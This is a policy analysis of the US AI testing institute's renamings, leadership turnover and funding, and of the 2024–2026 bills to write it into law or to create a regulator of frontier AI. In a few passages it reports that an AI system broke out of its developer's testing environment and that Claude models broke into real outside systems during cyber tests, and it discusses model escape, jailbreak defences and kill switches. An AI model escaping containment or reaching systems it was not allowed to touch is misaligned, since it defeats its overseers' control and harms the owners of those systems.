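The institute's role is even less visible in the government's dealings with OpenAI. Later in June, Cairncross's and Kratsios's White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first such request to an American company before a release. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government, which may have included CAISI, to have tested and approved the model, but Axios did not name CAISI among those making the request.

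### A second departure and a second name

Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws. According to 张, CNBC noted that the published list of participating agencies included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

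By October the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in 16 months. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters reported that the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute still had no permanent head.

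Critics told the agency the arrangement could lead the White House to alter or mute findings that displeased the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the President could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money.

### Money, staff and capacity

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP put the institute's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money from elsewhere in NIST. The Associated Press found that the lower figure was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The appropriation did not rise with prices, so it bought slightly less each year while the number of companies and models to test grew.

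Kratsios, who now helped to manage the institute, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said technical experts could easily earn more in the private sector and suggested recruiting them for limited tours of duty. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the 2024 House bill and of a new one, thought the institute would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

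There are far fewer public figures on the institute's staffing than on its funding. The Associated Press called the institute "tiny" and reported departures but did not say how many. The turnover in leadership is clearer, with Burns, Fall and Raman leading the institute in turn in 2026. Raman was running all of NIST while he led it.

The institute kept its place in NIST and its relations with the companies whose models it had tested under Biden. It gained access to three more developers, a role in evaluating AI systems for federal procurement, and a regular line of work on Chinese models. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the institute. But the institute lost stable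 leadership, control over publication and, probably, influence, since by the summer officials elsewhere were deciding what to do about the most dangerous models.

### What the 2024 bills would have changed

If Congress had passed either bill in December 2024 as it then stood, the law would have outlasted Biden's order, because a president cannot revoke a statute. The Senate bill's 90-day deadline for creating the institute would have fallen in March 2025, so Trump's officials would have had to meet it. They could have done so by keeping the institute they had inherited. The House bill would have required its centre only if Congress provided money, and Congress did provide it.

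The Senate bill would therefore have made it unlawful to close the institute, and so would the House bill while the funding lasted. Lutnick did not try to close it, and the bills would have had much less effect on what he and the White House did do.

| What happened | Senate bill, as approved in committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 2025 and 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
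| New mission, 2025 | Harder to drop listed tasks; new ones allowed | Slightly harder |
| Removal of Burns, 2026 | Untouched | Untouched |
| Threatened staff cuts, 2025 | Untouched | Untouched |
| Pause on public reports, 2026 | Untouched | Slightly harder |
| Flat funding, 2024 to 2026 | Untouched | Untouched |
| White House management, 2026 | Untouched unless the institute left NIST | Slightly harder |

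The two bills were clearest about the institute's name. The Senate bill, as the U.S. Congress printed it in December 2024, required that the institute "shall be known as" the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so Lutnick would have needed another act to change the name formally. The House bill also fixed a name, but one that already omitted "safety". An administration can work around such a rule, as Trump did in September 2025 when he gave the Department of Defense, whose name is set in law, the secondary title "Department of War". The Future of Life Institute had preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of similar bodies abroad and signalled cooperation with them. That benefit would have shrunk in February 2025, when the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

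The Senate bill would have partly limited the institute's change of mission. Its list of functions was compulsory, so the institute would have had to keep developing tools to detect and label AI-generated content, which its new mission statement does not mention, and to consult its consortium of companies, researchers and civil society every quarter. But the bill introduced the list with the word "include", so officials could still have added the study of Chinese models or the campaign against foreign regulation. The bill would not have restored work on bias either. Cruz's amendment would have written limits on that work into law, and a later president would have needed Congress to lift them.

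The House bill made most of its centre's activities optional, but the version Congress printed in September 2024 required NIST to support research on risks "across several timescales", not only demonstrable ones. A mission confined to demonstrable risks would have been a poor fit for that duty. NIST could probably have met the duty with a few research projects, since the bill did not specify how much work was enough.

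Neither bill would have protected Burns. The Senate committee's version did not provide for a director. The April 2024 version did, but it made the director answerable to the head of NIST and set no fixed term or grounds for dismissal. Under the House bill, the head of NIST would have been director or appointed someone else, and could have replaced that person after only four days. When Fall left and Raman took over, the institute happened to end up with the House bill's default arrangement, in which the head of NIST is also the institute's director.

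It is less clear whether the bills would have prevented the White House from managing the institute. The Senate bill placed the institute inside NIST, so moving it to the White House would have broken the law, but asking its officials to report informally to Kratsios and Cairncross would not have. The House bill made the head of NIST or an "appropriate designee" director, which would have given that official a better argument against sharing the job. But the President appoints the head of NIST and can dismiss him, so the argument would have had little effect if the White House insisted.

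The bills were weakest on staffing. Neither set a minimum number of employees or protected probationary workers. Both would have extended NIST's special power to appoint technical experts. That might have eased the recruitment problem Kratsios described, but it would not have required NIST to keep the people it hired.

The Senate bill might even have further restricted what the institute published. It required the institute to publish tools and guidelines for defending AI systems, but not test results. It allowed the institute to release only "aggregated, deidentified information" from companies' confidential material. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a definition of that phrase, because officials might read it as a ban on naming a model. Under that reading, the law itself would have barred any report that drew on confidential access from naming an American model. The restriction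 would not have applied to assessments of Chinese models with published weights, so the bill could have produced much the same pattern of publication as the White House did.

The House bill offered a little more. It bound the centre to rules on the open exchange of federal research and the prevention of its suppression, made under the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 science and technology law. The bill also allowed confidential complaints, and an order to withhold finished evaluations would have been an obvious subject for one. But the institute's staff work for NIST and were presumably already covered by its integrity rules, which did not stop the pause. Officials could also have argued that findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons were too sensitive to publish, and in some cases they would have been right.

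The bills would have changed almost nothing about the institute's funding. The Senate bill specified no amount for the institute, and the House bill's single year of funding matched what the institute received anyway. Even a $100 million authorization would only have given the institute's supporters a figure to cite when they asked the appropriations committees for more money.

Neither bill would have stopped Trump from giving the classified cyber tests to other agencies, since neither gave the institute an exclusive role. But the Senate bill's testbed programme would have covered cyberattacks, so the White House would have been building a second programme beside one that Congress had already required. That would have made the institute's parent agency harder to ignore.

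The House bill's ban on using information a company had given NIST to regulate that company would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the government. It would not have blocked the original export controls, because the warning came from Amazon and went to the Treasury. But if the government kept the controls because CAISI had tested Anthropic's changes and found them inadequate, Anthropic could have argued that officials were using its own information against it. The ban might have forced the Commerce Department to rely on the NSA's tests alone, or to lift the controls before it was satisfied.

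This assumes officials would have obeyed the law. A statutory duty gives congressional committees a firm basis for questioning officials and lets auditors check compliance. It is harder to enforce in court, because plaintiffs usually have to show a concrete injury, and few could show that they were injured because a testing institute did too little.

### Two readings of the institute's survival

The institute survived a change of president and the end of the order behind it, and it had more companies' models to test in 2026 than in 2024. One explanation is that it was useful. The administration wanted to know how Chinese models compared with American ones and what new models could do in a cyberattack, and few other civilian offices could provide that information. Companies wanted a single technical contact in Washington, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger institute in June 2026. Budd,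 a conservative Republican, defended the institute's publications against his own party's White House. If this explanation is right, the institute's good work protected it better than the 2024 bills would have, and a law passed over Cruz's objections might have made it a more partisan target.

The other reading is that the institute survived only because the administration allowed it to. Its supporters could not keep Burns in his job or keep its reports public. When its work became most important, the President gave the main classified role to others, and the White House moved to take over the institute's management. The administration wanted the parts that survived, so it is hard to tell whether they lasted because they were useful or because the institute was obedient.

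The evidence suggests that the second reading better explains how the institute was run, and the first why it still exists. Officials had a reason to keep a testing body because it was useful, but no reason to let it choose its own leader or publish findings that embarrassed them. The 2024 bills would not have required them to do either. The bills would have been most valuable under an administration that saw no use for the institute. Trump's officials came closest to that position in early 2025, before the Action Plan gave the institute new work, and even then they renamed it rather than closing it.

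## The 2026 bills to write the renamed US institute into law

In the first half of 2026, members of Congress wrote four measures that would give the renamed American institute a statutory basis. None had become law by early December. Republicans had controlled both chambers since January 2025, and most of the sponsors adapted their texts to the name and mission that the Trump administration had given the institute. Three of the measures would leave it with no power over AI developers. The other, a discussion draft released in June, would also require audits and ban some state AI laws for three years.

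### The four texts

In February, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their 2024 bill as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Young, a Republican, is now the lead sponsor. The new version keeps the 90-day deadline, the centre's mission and its seven original functions, and adds ten more. The added functions include examining safeguards against cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons, writing a toolkit for responding to AI security incidents, and listing occupations that need more trained workers. The bill still contains Ted Budd's restriction on China and Ted Cruz's rule on temporary experts, but not Cruz's directive on race, sex and bias.

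Ted Lieu's April bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, begins with a section on the institute and also covers research computing, federal agencies' use of AI, whistleblowers, deepfakes and education. That section closely follows the House bill that Lieu and Jay Obernolte wrote in 2024, including its funding condition and its mostly optional activities.

Obernolte then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They released it on 4 June as a 269-page draft and asked for comments before introducing it formally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft includes every function listed in the Senate bill and adds powers over AI companies that neither 2024 bill contained.

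Two weeks later, on 18 June, Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a much shorter bill that deals only with the institute. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors (*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

| | Senate bill (February) | Lieu's bill (April) | June draft | H.R. 9363 (June) |
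|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | No clause on appointment | Head of NIST, or a designee | Commerce Secretary appoints | Commerce Secretary appoints, acting through an under secretary |
| Duties | 17 required functions | Mostly optional activities | 27 required duties | Eight required duties |
| Standards | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, but other sections bind developers | Voluntary |
| Money authorized | None for the centre | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
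| Special technical appointments | 30 across NIST, until the end of 2035 | 15 across NIST, until 2029 | No limit | 15 for the centre |
| Yearly report to Congress | Work of the centre's consortium | Budget and goals | Budget, goals, staffing gaps, foreign competition, new AI capabilities | Much the same as the June draft |
| End date for the centre | None | After six years | After three years | After five years |

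### Who would run the institute, and what it would do

The Senate bill does not specify who would lead the centre, although a later section mentions its director. Under Lieu's bill, the head of NIST would lead it or choose someone else to do so. Obernolte's two texts would create a separate post and give the Commerce Secretary three months to fill it. H.R. 9363 also requires the Secretary to choose someone with suitable experience.

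Like the 2024 bills, none of the four sets a term of office or limits the grounds for dismissal, so none would have protected Collin Burns. H.R. 9363 would require the Secretary to replace the institute's acting head with an appointed director by a deadline, but the deadline covers only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely.

The duties in H.R. 9363 are mainly about security. The director would have to:

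- evaluate and improve defences against attacks such as jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards, and theft of a model's abilities;
- set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies, covering classified and unclassified tests;
- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries;
- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and publish the results;
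- assess whether developers follow those standards, and what stops them;
- compare American progress in AI with that of adversaries.

The word "safety" does not appear in H.R. 9363, whereas Lieu's bill lists it beside reliability and security throughout its section on the centre. The difference might matter less than it seems, because testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons was already the core of the institute's work under Biden, and H.R. 9363 would require work on both. But a director who wanted to drop research on loss of human control could do so more easily under H.R. 9363 than under Lieu's bill, which requires support for research on risks "across several timescales".

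All four texts keep the institute's own standards voluntary, but they differ on whose advice it must seek. The Senate bill and Lieu's bill would set up a consortium that includes universities and civil society as well as companies. H.R. 9363 would not set one up. Its director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, but would not have to consult the people the standard was meant to protect.

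The two bills also define frontier systems differently. The June draft uses a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. H.R. 9363 gives the institute 180 days to publish a definition based on what a system can do, and lets it update that definition later. The second method suits the subject better, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. It is also easier to adopt in a bill that imposes no duties on companies, because no company faces a fine if its model meets the definition.

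### Money and staff

The Senate bill authorizes no money for the centre. Lieu's bill would authorize up to $10 million, the amount Congress already appropriates. H.R. 9363 would authorize up to $20 million, and the June draft up to $100 million.

One clause in the June draft would partly free the institute from the yearly vote on its funding. The director could charge fees to licensed auditors and the largest developers, up to the cost of the work. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without a further appropriation. This would make the institute harder to underfund, but part of its budget would then depend on the companies it oversees. The director would set the fees by formal rule, however, and companies could not refuse to pay them.

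H.R. 9363 authorizes funds for six fiscal years, but the section that gives the centre its legal basis expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, that section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes funds.

The June draft is again the most generous on hiring. It would let the Commerce Secretary appoint any number of scientists and engineers outside the normal federal process and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. It would also abolish NIST's existing limit of 15 such appointments. H.R. 9363 would grant the same power but limit the centre to 15 appointments. NIST would keep its own 15 for as long as its separate hiring power lasted.

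The new limit is carelessly worded. It covers all appointments "under this subsection", and that subsection also contains the Secretary's general power to appoint the centre's staff. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary appoint only 15 people in total. The sponsors almost certainly meant to limit only the specially hired experts, but a lawyer in a hostile administration could argue for the literal reading.

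Both of Obernolte's texts give the Commerce Secretary, not the institute's director, the power to appoint staff. This may speed up hiring when the Secretary supports the institute, but a Secretary could also fill it with people the director did not want.

### Which clauses would bind the administration

Much of the four texts describes work the institute was already doing in 2026, such as testing models under voluntary agreements and comparing Chinese systems with American ones. Clauses requiring this work would change little for the present administration but would matter if a later one wanted to stop it.

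As with the 2024 bills, the requirement to create the centre would prevent any administration from lawfully closing it, though under Lieu's bill this would apply only while Congress funded it. The Senate bill and H.R. 9363 would also require it to be part of NIST. The June draft would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre but does not specify where in the department, which would leave more room to reorganise it.

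The most useful new protection responds to a problem that became obvious in the summer of 2026, when the White House gave other agencies the main role in classified testing. Under the June draft and H.R. 9363, the President's staff would have to include the institute's director in any interagency process they convened on AI policy. The director could also send advice directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Had this been law in June, the White House would have had to include the director in any such discussions, but it could still have given the classified tests to the National Security Agency, because the clause guarantees neither a vote nor a share of the work.

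H.R. 9363 would also let the director publish any evaluation of a model "as the Director determines appropriate". Neither 2024 bill settled the question of publication. When White House officials told the institute to pause its public reports that summer, a director with this power could have replied that the law left that decision to them. But the Commerce Secretary could have replaced the director, so the clause would have made the pause politically harder without preventing it.

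The same bill forbids the institute from releasing any information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent. An evaluation of an unreleased model usually depends on such information, so a company could prevent the institute from publishing much of an unfavourable report. The consent rule would give developers less reason to refuse access, but the public would see fewer results.

H.R. 9363 is less restrictive than the Senate bill about sharing companies' information within government. In the Senate bill, Young and Cantwell kept their 2024 rule that only the company and the centre may see confidential material. H.R. 9363 has no such rule and directs the centre to support exchanges of information about AI risks with other agencies, so the centre could warn the Defense Department about a dangerous model. But no federal, state or local body could use the information a company had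 supplied to regulate that company's related activity. Lieu's bill and the June draft contain similar bans.

The yearly reports would constrain officials less. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Secretary would have 90 days after each presidential budget to tell the science committees how much money the centre had, which skills it lacked and which dangerous abilities its director expected AI systems to gain. An administration that left the centre at $10 million would have to report that figure alongside the work the centre could not staff. But the Secretary would write the report and could play down the gaps.

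All four measures would also write the institute's name into law. Three use its 2025 name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. H.R. 9363 would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", although a clerical clause at the end of the bill still uses the 2025 name. By October the administration had put "Super Intelligence" into the title, so none of the measures matched the name in use.

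### Licensed auditors and a limit on state laws

The June draft would give the federal government new oversight of frontier AI developers in return for states giving up their own laws on developing models. The institute would run the federal oversight. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, summarised the proposal as codifying existing programmes while overriding state laws.

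The heaviest duties would fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have a year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and would have to comply with it. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to the institute within 15 days.

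Private auditors would check the companies' work. The draft calls them independent verification organisations, and the process would run as follows:

1. The institute's director writes rules on auditors' qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest.
2. A would-be auditor submits its tests and methods. The director may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
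3. Within a year of the act, and every six months after that, each large developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The auditor judges whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. "Acceptable" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.
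5. The auditor reports to the director, who can demand the supporting evidence, order extra audits, revoke the auditor's licence or refer the matter to the Attorney General.

If new information overturned an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it. Developers that refused an audit, denied access or misrepresented the results could be penalized up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue to enforce the rules.

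This would turn the institute from a testing office into a licensing authority, but it would still have no power of its own to block a model's release. The draft also lists no penalty for failing an audit. A company that hired its auditor, opened its records and honestly reported a finding of unacceptable risk would not have broken any of the listed duties. The director could write rules on when companies must take corrective action, so the draft's effect would depend heavily on how strict the director made them.

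Auditors would have wide immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that followed the institute's rules would be protected from liability. The immunity might attract firms to a business where claims could be enormous. But it would also remove a reason to be strict with a paying client, and the threat of losing a licence would become the main pressure on auditors to do their job properly.

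The draft's old and new parts also conflict. It repeats the 2024 House bill's ban on regulating companies with information they gave the institute under its list of duties. Running the audit system is one of those duties, so a developer could argue that the institute had no right to use the developer's audit material against it, which would defeat the purpose of the audits. A court might well reject that argument, since the audit sections expressly provide for enforcement, but the sponsors would need to fix the text before introducing it.

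In return, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. State laws of general application and laws on how people sell or use AI systems after release would survive. A state could still regulate an employer's use of AI in hiring, for example, but probably could not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities during training. The draft's stated reason is that model development is a matter of national economic importance that needs uniform federal oversight.

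The federal audits offered in exchange for the ban on state law would cover only the largest developers, but the ban would cover the development of any model. Some smaller developers would therefore face neither federal nor state rules written for them. The ban would apply as soon as the act took effect, while companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors.

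The institute's legal basis, the duties on developers, the audits and the ban on state laws would all expire together after three years. The shared expiry date would give each side a reason to negotiate a renewal, but it would give the institute little security, because its survival would again depend on an argument about state law.

### Who opposed the bargain

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, even though one of them, Trahan, had co-written it. The article described a "revolt" and linked it to labour unions and consumer advocates. The main objection was that states would have to stop enforcing protections for their residents.

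A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also objected, saying the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. That criticism has some merit, since the draft sets no penalty for failing an audit. But the draft would impose far more on developers than any federal law then in force, and would let state attorneys general help enforce it.

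Obernolte presented the draft as a clear national framework that would protect people from new risks without holding back American companies. The case for a single set of rules is reasonable, since a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. That case is strongest if the federal rules are at least as demanding as the state laws they replace, and the draft's opponents doubted they would be.

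### The committee vote of 25 June

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363 a week after Obernolte introduced it and three weeks after he released the larger draft. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that members approved it unanimously but gives no vote count. The committee voted 29–0 that day for another Obernolte bill, which would write into law the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing and data service for researchers.

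The committee left the budget open. The bill set it at $20 million a year, but both its sponsor and the committee's chair considered that too low. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in the June draft. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed and that the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor.

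Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, supported an increase in funding but wanted to authorize the institute "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount but did not say who might object to a larger one. House Republican leaders had resisted new agencies and new research spending in 2024, so a cautious chair had reason to send them a bill that authorized little spending.

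Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on critical technical experts. He acknowledged that the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported. The committee passed the bill unanimously with a limit of 15 special appointments and one-fifth of the money its sponsor wanted, without settling whether the institute would have the means to carry it out. The House could still change both figures later.

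### Why the separate bill moved faster

H.R. 9363 probably moved first because it left out all the disputed provisions. It does not preempt state law, require audits or impose fines, and it explicitly gives the director no new power to regulate. Members who opposed preemption or audits could therefore vote for it. The same committee had approved a similar bill by voice vote in 2024, so many of its members already knew the subject.

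The committee's jurisdiction probably helped too. That day it also approved bills on federal data for training AI and on documentation for AI models. Both subjects appear in the June draft, as does the research resource, so in effect the committee passed some of the draft's scientific parts separately. It did not take up the sections on state law, financial crime or whistleblower protection, most of which other committees would normally handle.

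H.R. 9363, the stand-alone bill for the institute, would keep it in law for two years longer than the June draft would, but with $80 million less a year, no income from fees, a limit on special hiring and no authority over auditors. The bill would also have to compete for floor time without support from companies that mainly wanted a limit on state laws. Obernolte continued to lead work on the larger draft after the committee vote.

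On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed the oversight parts separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original co-sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill was drawn from the June draft and included audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because the institute's legal basis was now in a different bill from the dispute over state law, Congress could write the institute into law without resolving that dispute.

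### Where the bills stood in December 2026

H.R. 9363 had the clearest record of progress. As of mid-November, nearly five months after the committee vote, AIP listed no further action on it. Like the two 2024 bills, it had cleared committee and then stalled before reaching the floor.

The June draft was meant for comment, and its sponsors had moved its main parts into separate bills. Lieu's package overlapped with several bills that the Science Committee approved in June, including one on the research resource and another on voluntary tracking of AI flaws, so parts of it could advance even if the package did not. It is unclear whether any committee has acted on the Young–Cantwell bill. In the Senate, the bill needs the cooperation of the Commerce Committee. Cruz, the main opponent of the bill's predecessor, now chairs that committee.

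The annual defence bill was again the obvious way to pass a codification measure by the end of the year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is uncertain whether either version, or the final bill, includes any of the language on the institute. Negotiators can add material at the last stage, where the 2024 attempt failed.

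This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not become law by then will expire. H.R. 9363 would lose its number, its co-sponsors and its unanimous committee vote, and Obernolte or another member would have to reintroduce it. The Senate bill would have to be introduced for the third Congress in a row. The June draft has no formal status, but its sponsors would have to build support for it again in the next Congress.

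The institute would not lapse if these bills failed, because it never depended on them. Its staffing does face a deadline, because NIST's special power to appoint technical experts expires during 2027. The Senate bill and Lieu's bill would extend that power, the June draft would make it permanent, and H.R. 9363 would give the institute its own. If all four fail and the new Congress does not act in time, NIST will lose the power.

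## The proposals of autumn 2026 for a US regulator of frontier AI

The bills that committees approved in 2024 and June 2026 would have given the American institute a legal basis but no power over AI developers. By December 2026 some members of Congress wanted a regulator that could order developers to do safety work and stop them from releasing a dangerous model. Their three main texts, none of which is law, were Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican.

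### From a voluntary tester to a regulator

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 made the idea more urgent. In July an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch, as Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that testers had told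 the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Because these failures happened during testing, a government institute that examined models by invitation might never have seen them.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his request to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, urged House leaders to act immediately (Office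 of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

Some senior Republicans were also moving toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). His support matters because the FRONTIER Act went to his committee first, with part of it going to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

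### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Trahan based the first version, introduced in July, on their June draft. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks by the time they deployed it, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they used only internally. The bill kept the June draft's fines and its requirement that developers report serious incidents.

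Licensed private auditors, or verifiers, would still examine the largest developers, but the Under Secretary would oversee the auditors instead of the institute's director. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's work, whereas the June draft gave the institute no power of its own to block a release.

The July bill left out the institute's legal basis, which Obernolte had put in a separate bill, H.R. 9363, so Congress could have created the regulator without giving the institute a statute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argued that the new regulator might also start out weak. It also objected that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not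 extend the law to cover them.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explained. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

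### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a legislative package. It would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. As under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would carry out the evaluations.

The two bills differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release its model unless the government intervened, while the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval. An understaffed regulator would therefore tend to let dangerous models through under the first bill, and to delay safe ones or approve them carelessly under the second.

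Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The President's June order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). But within weeks, officials had forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to restrict another. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know in advance what they had to show and who would decide.

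### The SAFE AI Act draft

Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They published the draft text on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

It is the only one of the three that would have the government test models itself. Federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If the law had been in force in the summer, this provision might have covered the owners of the systems that AI agents broke into.

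The draft would give the existing institute some of the regulator's strongest powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the institute could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew or what went into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the draft became law on 1 January 2027, government evaluators would probably not be working inside companies under it until mid-2028.

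### Leadership, money and staff

The three bills would give officials far more power than earlier bills did, so it matters more who can dismiss them. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the bills, mention no fixed term or protection from dismissal for the head of the regulator in any of them. Unless a law provides otherwise, a president can dismiss an under secretary at will. The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft would belong to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet. A president who wanted a model released could therefore tell the Secretary not to block it.

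The comparison also does not mention budgets or special hiring powers, and the SAFE draft would need a great deal of both. If the institute split its present $10 million equally among six leading developers, it would have less than $1.7 million for evaluators at each and nothing for its other work. Obernolte estimated that even voluntary testing would cost close to $100 million a year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem in June about another proposal that relied on the government's AI safety institute to check models before release. It warned that such a requirement would have real force only if the safety institute had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

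### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The company confirmed the draft was genuine and said it reflected proposals it had been making since June. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme.

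Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

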